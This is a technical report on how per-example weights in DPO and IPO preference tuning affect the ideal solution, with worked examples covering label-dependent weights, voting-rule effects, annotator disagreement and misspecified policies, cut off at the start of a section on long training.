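# Do per-example weights change what preference-tuned language models learn?

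## What is a per-example weight, and what would count as an effect?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model has learned to continue text and usually to follow instructions, and developers adjust it further with comparisons. A person or another AI model looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The prompt, the preferred (chosen) response and the other (rejected) response form a preference pair. UltraFeedback, a public dataset often used in this literature, has about 60,000 such pairs, annotated by GPT-4.

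Many methods multiply each preference pair's training loss by a positive number, called a per-example weight, so that some pairs count more than others. A pair might get more weight because its label looks more trustworthy, or because it is closer to the inputs the model will receive in use. The effect a weight can have depends on the loss it multiplies.

### From comparisons to a loss

The usual assumption about where the labels come from is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that also serves to rate sports teams. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

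$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing.

The older way to use the labels has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a network $r_\phi$ that outputs a score for each response. They train it by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. They then tune the policy $\pi_\theta$ (the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, with parameters $\theta$) to score highly while staying close to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed model that is normally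 the one tuning started from. A coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got rid of the separate reward model. The policy that makes the best trade between reward and distance has a known form: take $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiply each response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and renormalize. Solving that for the reward gives

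$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $Z(x)$ is the normalizing constant. It is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs. What remains is the margin of pair $i$,

$$m_i(\theta) = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right),$$

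and the DPO loss over $N$ pairs is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta), \qquad \ell_i(\theta) = -\log\sigma\big(m_i(\theta)\big).$$

The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference policy, so every margin starts at zero. A pair's loss keeps falling as its margin grows, however large the margin gets.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, saw a weakness there. Suppose raters prefer one response 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then puts the right margin at $\log 4$, about 1.4. But a dataset with a single label for that pair records a unanimous verdict, and no finite margin is large enough to satisfy it, whatever the value of $\beta$. Their alternative, IPO, swaps the logistic loss for a squared one with a finite target. Up to a constant factor, and with $\beta$ for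 the coefficient that they call $\tau$, it is

$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(m_i(\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO gives every pair the same target of 1/2, however strong the underlying preference is. If the reference policy gives each of two responses 50% and raters always prefer one of them, DPO drives that response's probability to 100% for any $\beta$. IPO stops at 62% when $\beta = 1$ and at 99% when $\beta = 0.1$.

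### Weights and repetition

With weights $w_i > 0$ the loss becomes

$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

*Forward versus Backward* (2026), a study of preference tuning for reasoning, includes exactly this form as a way to emphasize high-quality examples. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect where the loss is lowest. Doubling every weight doubles the loss without moving its lowest point, but it also makes plain gradient descent take steps twice as long and any separate penalty term in the loss count for relatively less.

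Giving a pair an integer weight is the same as repeating it. This is a two-line derivation, not a published result. If $w_1 = 3$, then $3\ell_1 = \ell_1 + \ell_1 + \ell_1$, which is what three copies of the pair would contribute. The equality holds at every $\theta$, so (with the same constant in front of the sum) the two losses have the same gradients and minimizers. Fractional weights work the same way, since weights of 1.5 and 1 amount to three copies of one pair and two of the other.

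So a weight adds no new information. A weight of ten counts one judge's verdict as if ten judges had agreed on it, even if the verdict was a mistake. Any claim about weights on a fixed dataset is also a claim about duplicated examples, so thinking about duplicates is a useful way to check intuitions about weights.

In practice, weighting a pair by ten can have a different effect from including ten copies of it, because training computes stochastic gradients on a small batch of examples at a time. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the weight multiplies the pair's gradient by ten in the one step where the pair comes up, while the copies contribute ten ordinary gradients at scattered steps, each newly computed. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, call the two approaches "statistically equivalent" but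 found that resampling did better in experiments on regression, classification and off-policy prediction.

The best-known reason to weight examples is to correct for training data drawn from the wrong mix, which is called importance weighting. In *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, Kimura and Hino (2024) describe the standard method, which weights each input by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. If 90% of training prompts are casual chat and 10% are about code, and the target is an even split, chat pairs get a weight of about 0.56 and code pairs a weight of 5. The weighted loss on the training distribution then equals, in expectation, the ordinary loss on the target distribution. This holds only if the two distributions differ just in their mix of inputs, and judges would label a given pair the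 same way under both. Kimura and Hino also review weights for other purposes, including handling noisy labels and improving fairness between subgroups.

### The multiplier that DPO already has

Even without added weights, DPO does not push equally on every pair. The gradient of one weighted term, which He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP^2DPO*, write out in slightly different notation, is

$$\nabla_\theta\,(w_i\,\ell_i) = -\,w_i\;\sigma(-m_i)\;\nabla_\theta m_i .$$

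The factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ comes from differentiating the logistic loss. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 once the margin reaches 2, and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It is 0.88 for a pair that the policy has moved the wrong way, to a margin of −2. Rafailov and colleagues call it a "dynamic, per-example importance weight", which is a confusing name here because "importance weight" usually means a ratio between two distributions, and this factor is unrelated to that. They found that the language model could degenerate without it.

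This built-in factor can become very uneven. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, summed it over training for 1,000 pairs in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the top tenth of pairs accounted for 11–12% of the total, close to an even split. After three epochs, they accounted for 44–52%. An experiment comparing weighted with "unweighted" DPO therefore compares two uneven schemes. The multiplier on a pair's gradient is the product $w_i\,\sigma(-m_i)$, so a pair with weight 10 and margin 5 gets a multiplier of 0.07, compared with 0.5 for a pair with weight 1 and margin 0.

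IPO's gradient has a corresponding factor, $2(m_i - \tfrac12)$, which shrinks to zero at the target $m_i = \tfrac12$ and changes sign beyond it. This factor is derived the same way and is again not a published result.

### Fixed, recomputed and label-dependent weights

A fixed weight is a number, set for a pair before training, that scales the pair's gradient by the same amount at every step. The per-pair $\beta$ that He and colleagues propose is not equivalent to such a weight, as they prove, because $\beta$ also sits inside the logistic function, so its influence changes during training. Raising one pair's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.3 at first triples that pair's gradient, as a weight of 3 would. Once the policy has raised the pair's log-probability ratio by 10, the gradient is only about half of what it would be with $\beta = 0.1$.

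Other methods recompute the weight from the current policy at every step. The main example is *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which addresses off-policy data, meaning responses that some other model wrote. If we sampled pairs of responses from the current policy and kept only those labelled in the dataset, each pair would appear in the long run in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, so WPO uses that product as the weight. Whole responses have tiny probabilities, so in practice it takes a per-token average and rescales it so that text typical of the policy gets a weight near 1. It also blocks the gradient from flowing through the weight. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech* (2026) explains that the model could otherwise lower its loss by changing the weight. As a result, each step follows the gradient of a slightly different loss, rather than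 of a single fixed one.

Whether a weight depends on the label is separate from whether it changes over time. A weight is label-independent if it would be the same had the judge picked the other response, and label-dependent otherwise. For example, a weight based on the absolute difference in length between the two responses is label-independent, but a weight that is large when the chosen response is the longer one is label-dependent. WPO's product is symmetric in the two responses, so it is label-independent at any given moment, though the labels affect it indirectly by training the policy. DPO's built-in factor is label-dependent because swapping the labels turns $\sigma(-m_i)$ into $\sigma(m_i)$.

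The distinction has teeth. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, consider a pair for which a fraction $q$ of the observed labels favor response $a$. They give weight $g^+$ to labels for $a$ and $g^-$ to labels against it. The margin in favor of $a$ that minimizes the expected DPO loss is then

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g^+}{g^-}.$$

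With $q = 0.7$ and $g^+$ twice $g^-$, the best-fitting policy behaves as though 82% of labels had favored $a$. Such weights in effect edit the labels, which suits Qu and colleagues' aim of undoing labeling errors. When $g^+ = g^-$, the second term is zero and the weight has no effect on this ideal solution.

### Four senses of "effect"

Claims that weights "matter" or "don't matter" can refer to at least four different things.

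One possible effect is a change in the minimizer, the parameter setting at which the loss is lowest. A large language model may not have a single minimizer, because an overparameterized model has enough free parameters to fit its training data in many different ways. Data are separable if some parameter setting gives every example a positive margin. If margins are also linear in the parameters, as in the approximation that Sasaki and Sato use, scaling that setting up lowers the DPO loss indefinitely, so no finite minimizer exists.

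A weight can also affect the path of training, meaning which pairs the model fits early and what its parameters are after, say, 500 steps. If training ends before the loss has settled at its minimum, which is called early stopping, a difference in path produces a different finished model.

A weight could also affect the probabilities of the responses that the model actually produces. The loss doesn't fully determine these, because a margin only compares two responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 is consistent with the chosen response losing 10 units of log-probability while the rejected one loses 30. Sasaki and Sato note that a fall in the probability of preferred responses is a known outcome of DPO. The lost probability must move to other responses, possibly ones that appear in no pair, and the loss may not determine which. Azar and colleagues give a three-response example in which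 the data cover only two of the responses, and infinitely many policies reach the same minimum. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero IPO loss on a pair still gives the rejected response the higher probability if the reference policy favors that response strongly enough. A weight could therefore change margins noticeably but change sampled text very little, or the reverse.

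The most demanding sense of "effect" is a change in behavior that survives later training. Developers often go on to tune a model with other data and objectives. To test for a lasting effect, one would give the same further training to two models, one trained with per-example weights and one without, and check whether they still respond differently.

Under idealized assumptions, label-independent weights don't change the best solution, and on separable data long training can erase their earlier effects. Yet Zhou and colleagues improved results by training for only one or two epochs with weights symmetric in the two responses. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for a Llama 3 model. It is unclear which of the idealized assumptions fail in runs like these, and how long the difference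 lasts.

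## Do weights change the ideal solution?

Label-independent weights leave the best policy unchanged whenever a single policy minimizes every pair's loss. Three assumptions that usually accompany DPO guarantee such a policy: the data are unlimited, judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the policy can give any response any probability. Without these assumptions, such a policy may not exist, and the weights then affect how well the best policy fits each pair.

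### Why the invariance holds

The proof is a derivation made here from standard parts. Take a prompt and two responses $a$ and $b$. Let $d_{ab}$ be the frequency of this pair in the data, $w_{ab} > 0$ its weight, and $p_{ab}$ the chance that a judge prefers $a$. The weight may depend on the prompt and the two responses, but on nothing else. With unlimited data the labels for the pair split in exactly the proportion $p_{ab}$ to $1-p_{ab}$, so the weighted DPO loss is

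$$L_w = \sum_{\text{pairs}} d_{ab}\,w_{ab}\,\Big[-p_{ab}\log\sigma(m_{ab}) - (1-p_{ab})\log\sigma(-m_{ab})\Big],$$

where $m_{ab}$ is the margin in favor of $a$. The derivative of the bracket with respect to $m_{ab}$ is $\sigma(m_{ab}) - p_{ab}$. It is zero at only one point, $m_{ab} = \log\frac{p_{ab}}{1-p_{ab}}$, and the bracket rises on both sides of it. Neither the frequency nor the weight appears in that formula, so each pair has its own best margin whatever its weight.

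A single policy can have all of these margins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal $r^*(a) - r^*(b)$. The policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r^*/\beta)$ has that margin on every pair, because its normalizing constant cancels. This policy therefore minimizes every bracket. All the coefficients are positive, so any policy with a different margin on even one pair has a higher loss. Raising a pair's weight from 1 to 100 increases the loss from a wrong margin on that pair but doesn't change the right margin.

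Since weighting a pair is the same as repeating it, a theorem about how often pairs come up also applies to label-independent weights. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that DPO's best policy is the same for every way of sampling responses if and only if the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model. To prove the "only if" part, they consider sampling almost nothing but two responses, $i$ and $j$. The best policy must then fit $p_{ij}$. If the best policy never changes with the sampling, it must fit every other pair exactly too, and preferences that one policy can fit exactly follow a Bradley–Terry model.

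### Weights that depend on the label

A label-dependent weight changes the ideal solution even when all three assumptions hold, because it effectively changes $p_{ab}$. By Qu and colleagues' formula, the fitted odds are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two labels' weights. Suppose 70% of judges prefer $a$, which gives odds of $0.7/0.3 = 2.33$. If the minority label gets three times the majority label's weight, the odds fall to $0.7/0.9 = 0.78$. The fitted probability drops to 44%, the margin goes from $+0.85$ to $-0.25$, and the preference flips, which more data would not correct. A 70% preference flips whenever the minority label's weight is more than 2.33 times the majority label's, and the threshold falls to 1.22 for a 55% preference.

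Some label-dependent weights are equivalent to a change in the reward (again a derivation). Suppose a pair's weight depends only on its chosen response, say 2 if that response cites a source and 1 if it doesn't. If only one of the two responses has a citation, the log-odds shift by $\log 2$ toward it. Otherwise they don't change. Judges would produce exactly the same preferences if citing a source added $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to a response's reward, so the weighted preferences still follow a Bradley–Terry model, but with a different reward.

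Suppose an example gets a weight of 2 whenever its chosen response is the longer one. Among a long, a medium and a short response, the log-odds of each comparison then shift by $\log 2$ toward the longer response. For a consistent reward, the shift between long and short would have to be the sum of the other two shifts, $2\log 2$. The altered preferences therefore no longer fit any Bradley–Terry model, so the label-independent weights in the same loss also start to affect the ideal solution.

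Recomputed weights that emphasize hard pairs have a milder effect. Let the weight be $\sigma(-m)^\gamma$, where $m$ is the current margin of the labelled pair, and treat the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. The updates then balance when the fitted odds equal the true odds raised to the power $1/(1+\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 1$, the model learns a 70% preference as about 60%. This kind of weight shrinks margins toward zero but never reverses their sign (a derivation, not a published result).

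It isn't always obvious whether a weight depends on the label. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare scores for choosing which pairs to train on, which amounts to giving each pair a weight of 0 or 1. One score subtracts the policy's signed margin from the reward model's. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes this score, so it depends on the label. The score they recommend uses the absolute value of both margins, so swapping the responses has no effect. In their example, the reward model prefers a wrong answer by 6.2 while the policy prefers the right one by 5.5. The signed score is 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so it would favor training on a mistake. The absolute version gives 0.7, below its average of about 1.3.

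### Pairs with zero weight

The proof needs positive weights. A weight of zero removes the pair from the loss, which may then no longer determine some probabilities. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) explains that one can take any policy that minimizes the DPO loss, multiply the probabilities of all responses in the data for a prompt by a common factor, distribute the remaining probability over the other responses in any way, and still have a minimizer.

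For example, suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives equal probability to four responses, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. Judges compare only $A$ and $B$, and prefer $A$ 70% of the time. Every policy that gives $A$ and $B$ probabilities in the ratio 7 to 3 is optimal. One such policy gives the four responses 35%, 15%, 25% and 25%. Another gives them 0.7%, 0.3%, 1% and 98%, so it almost always produces a response that no judge compared.

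Removing one pair is often harmless, though. If the data still compare $A$ with $B$ and $B$ with $C$, and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the margin between $A$ and $C$ is the sum of the other two. The loss determines all the relative probabilities as long as the remaining comparisons link the responses, directly or through others. If a response has no remaining link, the loss doesn't determine its probability. The ideal solution is therefore discontinuous at a weight of zero. If only one comparison involves $C$, weighting it by 1 or 0.001 gives the same solution, but weighting it by 0 leaves the probability of $C$ undetermined.

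When the loss doesn't determine a response's probability, the starting point and the optimizer do. In an analysis that ignores interactions between responses, Kim and colleagues find that a gradient step doesn't change the probability of a response outside the data, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves a matching result for high-reward responses. But real models share parameters across responses. After one step on a single pair, Kim and colleagues saw little change in unrelated responses, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. Setting a pair's weight to zero therefore doesn't fix the probabilities of its responses, because training on other pairs can still change them.

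### Preferences that no single reward explains

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways human preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. People's choices can form cycles, with $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators can also want different things.

IPO is the easiest method to analyze here, because its solution has a formula. Chen and colleagues collect the preferences for one prompt in a matrix $P$, where $P_{ij}$ is the chance that response $i$ beats response $j$ and $P_{ii} = \tfrac12$. They draw both responses of each pair independently from a sampling distribution $\mu$, so a pair's frequency is proportional to $\mu_i\mu_j$. The best policy is

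$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \odot \text{softmax}(\tilde\beta P\mu),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, softmax exponentiates each entry and rescales the results to sum to one, and $\tilde\beta$ is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ used for DPO above. The $i$-th entry of $P\mu$ is response $i$'s average win rate against opponents drawn from $\mu$.

The formula comes from minimizing the expected IPO loss, which for a single pair is lowest at the margin $P_{ij} - \tfrac12$. Generally, no set of scores has differences that match all of these margins, so IPO fits the scores by least squares, weighting each pair by $\mu_i\mu_j$. Setting the derivative with respect to response $i$'s score to zero gives a score of $\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}$, up to a constant shared by all responses.

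Now take three responses with $P_{12} = 0.55$, $P_{13} = 0.55$ and $P_{23} = 0.95$. Response 1 narrowly beats both of the others, and response 2 crushes response 3. With uniform sampling, the average win rates are

- response 1: $(0.50 + 0.55 + 0.55)/3 = 0.533$
- response 2: $(0.45 + 0.50 + 0.95)/3 = 0.633$
- response 3: $(0.45 + 0.05 + 0.50)/3 = 0.333$

so response 2 comes first. With sampling probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 the win rates become 0.5275, 0.5225 and 0.275, and response 1 comes first. With a uniform reference policy and $\tilde\beta = 10$ (DPO's $\beta = 0.1$), response 1's probability goes from 26% to 49% and response 2's from 71% to 47%. The order changes when response 3 makes up less than a ninth of the samples.

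Weights alone can produce the same change. Under uniform sampling, the top response changes when the pair of responses 1 and 2 gets 4.5 times the weight of each of the other two pairs. This happens even though the weights are positive and label-independent, the data are unlimited and the policy is unrestricted. The top response also changes under DPO. Solving its equations numerically for this example puts response 2 ahead by a margin of 0.44 with equal weights, and response 1 ahead by 0.02 with the 4.5-fold weight.

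WPO, a realistic method, could produce such weights. In its ideal form, its weight for a pair is the product of the two responses' probabilities under the policy. If response 3 is poor and the policy rarely writes it, the pair of responses 1 and 2 would therefore get more weight than the pairs that include response 3.

It is debatable which answer is right. Response 1 beats every other response head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner in voting theory, but Response 2 does better against an average opponent. Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences for which IPO fails to put a Condorcet winner first. Whenever a Condorcet winner exists, some sampling distribution makes IPO put it first, such as one that draws the winner almost every time. Chen and colleagues also construct preferences for which changing the sampling distribution can move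 the best response to any position except last. For other preferences, no sampling distribution recovers the full order, even though the preferences contain no cycle.

Weights on pairs are more flexible than sampling of responses, because they don't have to take the form $\mu_i\mu_j$. If a strict order exists, one can put nearly all the weight on pairs of adjacent responses (first against second, second against third, and so on). These comparisons never conflict, so IPO fits each of them almost exactly and recovers the order. (This is a derivation.) However, one has to know the order before choosing the weights.

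Weights matter even more when preferences form a cycle. Suppose response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta$. Under uniform sampling, all three tie. If the data contain response 1 twice as often as either of the others, response 3 ranks first because it beats response 1. Chen and colleagues also find that cycles can make the policy oscillate when its own outputs supply the next round's data.

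It is less clear how often such cases occur. Chen and colleagues built preference matrices from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses scored on several qualities, by choosing a random quality for each comparison. After filtering, they had 118 matrices with cycles and 4,924 that were "strongly transitive", meaning that the preference between two responses is at least as strong as the preferences between either of them and any response ranked in between. They prove that IPO keeps the right order for strongly transitive preferences under any sampling. But the filtering left out cases like the example above, which has no cycle and isn't strongly transitive, so order reversals may be less rare than these counts suggest.

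Weights can change how strongly IPO prefers one response to another even when they can't change the order. This happens even with Bradley–Terry preferences, which are strongly transitive. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and $\tilde\beta = 10$, IPO favors response 1 over response 2 by odds of 7.7 to 1 under uniform sampling and 9.3 to 1 under the 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 sampling. DPO's margin between them is 1 in both cases. The invariance theorem therefore applies to the logistic loss matched with Bradley–Terry judges, and it no longer holds when IPO's loss replaces the logistic loss.

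### Annotators who disagree

The preferences in the three-response example could come from annotators who are each consistent. Suppose 50% rank the responses 1, 2, 3, 5% rank them 1, 3, 2, and 45% rank them 2, 3, 1. Pooling their votes gives 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95. If the training data doesn't include who gave each label, the model can learn only from the pooled numbers.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, which includes annotators' identities and anything else that affects the labels but isn't an input to the model. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry reward learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. In the example, response 2 scores 0.70, response 1 scores 0.55 and response 3 scores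 0.25. Response 2 wins even though a majority ranks response 1 first, because the other 45% rank response 1 last.

Their proof rests on the condition that the derivative of the loss is zero at the minimum. Without regularization, this says that for each response $a$

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c)\big) = \sum_{c\neq a} p(a,c),$$

where $\hat u$ is the learned reward. The fitted model has to reproduce each response's total win rate, though it may get individual comparisons wrong. A higher total requires a higher reward, which gives the Borda ranking. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, derive the corresponding equations with regularization.

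The theorem assumes that all pairs are equally common. Deriving the weighted case gives each term on both sides a factor $w_{ac}$, so the model reproduces weighted win rates instead. If the weights have the product form $\mu_a\mu_c$, the factor $\mu_a$ cancels and the ranking follows the entries of $P\mu$, as it does for IPO. Weights change the mix of opponents that the Borda count depends on.

Near-duplicates have the same effect. If the example has five nearly identical versions each of responses 1 and 2 but still only one response 3, response 3's share of the data drops to one eleventh, and the versions of response 1 overtake those of response 2, although no annotator's opinion has changed. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning is vulnerable to such copies when annotators differ. Their remedy gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, and they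 prove that it prevents large shifts in the learned reward. With a single Bradley–Terry annotator and enough comparisons, the standard method recovers the true reward.

Hidden context can also make a label-independent weight act as a label-dependent one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes and always vote against it, while the other 20% have low incomes and always vote for it. If every label from a low-income user gets a weight of 5, the weighted share of votes for the information rises from 20% to 56%. This weight is label-independent by the usual definition, since it would be the same whichever way the user had voted. But the model doesn't see incomes, and the weight is correlated with the votes, so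 it acts as a label-dependent one. For this reason the proof lets the weight depend only on the prompt and the two responses. A weight based on the annotator, the source of the data or the labelling instructions can break the invariance for a single pair, without any conflict between pairs.

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives an idea of how large such effects could be. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% for the model trained on the helpfulness half, 3.7% for the harmlessness half and 25.1% for both. Training on only one half amounts to giving the other a weight of zero, while training on both weights them equally. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect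 of hidden context, because the two halves contain different conversations and a zero weight also removes one half's conversations from training.

Comparisons can't reveal everything about a divided population, however they are weighted. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank responses by average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a related limit that holds even if every user follows a Bradley–Terry model. In the Pell Grant case, the votes don't show that the information matters greatly to a few students and slightly bothers the rest. A weight of 5 on the minority could express that difference, but choosing that weight would require information from outside the votes.

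### A policy that cannot fit every pair

The third assumption concerns the policy. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, keep the Bradley–Terry judges and the unlimited data but let the policy have a limited number of parameters. Each parameter setting implies a reward for every response, namely $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. They prove that DPO picks, from the rewards that the policy can express, the one that minimizes

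$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{ab}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*_{ab}\,\|\,p^{\theta}_{ab}\big),$$

where $n_{ab}$ is the number of comparisons of that pair, $p^*_{ab}$ and $p^\theta_{ab}$ are the true and fitted preference probabilities, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. This is a projection, in that DPO replaces the true reward with the closest one available. The counts define "closest". If the true reward is available, every divergence can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise they do, and a label-independent weight multiplies a pair's count.

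The example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is best. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. The implied rewards are $\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and 0, with $\alpha = \beta\theta$, so the policy can raise response 1's implied reward only by lowering response 2's.

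The three comparisons call for different values of $\alpha$:

- Response 1 should trail response 2 by 1. The implied difference is $2\alpha$, so the best value is $\alpha = -0.5$.
- Response 1 should lead response 3 by 1. The implied difference is $\alpha$, so the best value is $\alpha = 1$.
- Response 2 should lead response 3 by 2. The implied difference is $-\alpha$, so the best value is $\alpha = -2$.

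If comparisons of responses 1 and 3 vastly outnumber the others, $\alpha$ ends up close to 1, and the policy prefers response 1 to response 2. The comparisons of responses 1 and 3 were all accurate, and none involved response 2.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that the reversal occurs when the counts are unequal enough. The table shows how much weight this takes in the example. It gives numerical solutions with $\beta = 1$, starting from equal counts and raising the weight of one pair. These figures were calculated for this report and have not been published.

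| Weight on the pair of responses 1 and 3 | $\alpha$ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 35%, 32%, 33% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 0.85 |

The preference flips at a weight of about 3.65, well within the range that a weighting scheme might use. Above that weight, tuning makes the policy worse than the reference policy, whose average reward is 1. Since the example assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, neither a larger dataset nor longer training would help.

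The older two-step method avoids this particular problem if its separate reward model can express the true reward. The invariance proof then applies to the reward model, so the pair weights don't affect its ideal solution. The second step optimizes the limited policy against the correct reward, and Gopalan and colleagues note that this never lowers the average reward, whatever the policy class.

The problem returns when the reward model is limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that, when rewards are linear in a response's features, Bradley–Terry fitting can rank one response above another even though every voter prefers the second. The theorem covers every strictly convex loss whose minimum isn't at a margin of zero, so IPO's squared loss has the same problem.

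*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) attributes a similar failure to a cap on the size of a linear reward. Under the cap, common comparisons have more influence over how the fit uses the limited size. If the reward can produce any set of differences between the responses, any finite minimizer respects unanimous preferences. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss fixes the failure by making the loss respect both unanimity and majority preferences.

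### Which assumptions do language models break?

Language models don't strictly meet any of these conditions. Gopalan and colleagues point out that a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible combinations of prompt and response, so it can't set every probability independently. They also report indirect evidence that this matters in practice. Their modified method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset for each response in the training data to account for what the policy can't express. Training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. This fits their theory, but the offsets could also help in other ways, such as by compensating for labeling errors, and the experiment didn't vary any per-example weights.

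A model that could never fit all possible comparisons may still fit a finite training set. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 60,000 pairs has over 100,000 parameters per pair. If it can give every training pair its best margin at once, the pairs don't conflict, and the logic of the invariance proof applies to the training loss. The projection theorem describes a model with too few parameters for its data, but preference-tuned language models may be closer to having more than enough.

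The structure of common datasets supports the same conclusion. Cycles and Borda counts involve several comparisons among responses to one prompt, but datasets commonly have only one pair per prompt. In that case, some Bradley–Terry model fits any preference probability, and an unrestricted policy could meet each pair's target separately. Conflicts must then come from the parameters that prompts share. Comparisons for two prompts that the model treats alike can conflict just as two comparisons for the same prompt can, and how often this happens depends as much on the model as on the judges.

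The labels cause a more basic problem. The proof has a finite target because each pair's labels split in the proportion $p_{ab}$, but Huang and colleagues note that in typical DPO datasets an external reward model assigns the labels, always choosing the response with the higher score. A single consistent reward may well underlie such labels, but they don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, since a tiny difference in reward determines the label with the same certainty as a large one. The best margin for every pair is then infinite, as it is for any pair with only one label. With or without weights, an unrestricted policy's margins keep growing as long as training continues.

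## Does long training erase the weights?

If every margin can grow forever, the loss has no minimum for the per-example weights to shift. The weights could still change the direction in which the parameters move during training. For models that are linear in their parameters, that direction doesn't depend on the weights after long enough training. The amount of training this takes differs greatly between DPO and IPO, and between plain gradient descent and the optimizers that developers use.

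### Training without a minimum

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a linear classifier with a logistic loss. Write $x_i$ for the features of example $i$, with their signs flipped if the label is negative, so that the margin is $\theta\cdot x_i$ and a positive margin means a correct answer. With weights added, the loss is

$$L_w(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \log\!\big(1+e^{-\theta\cdot x_i}\big).$$

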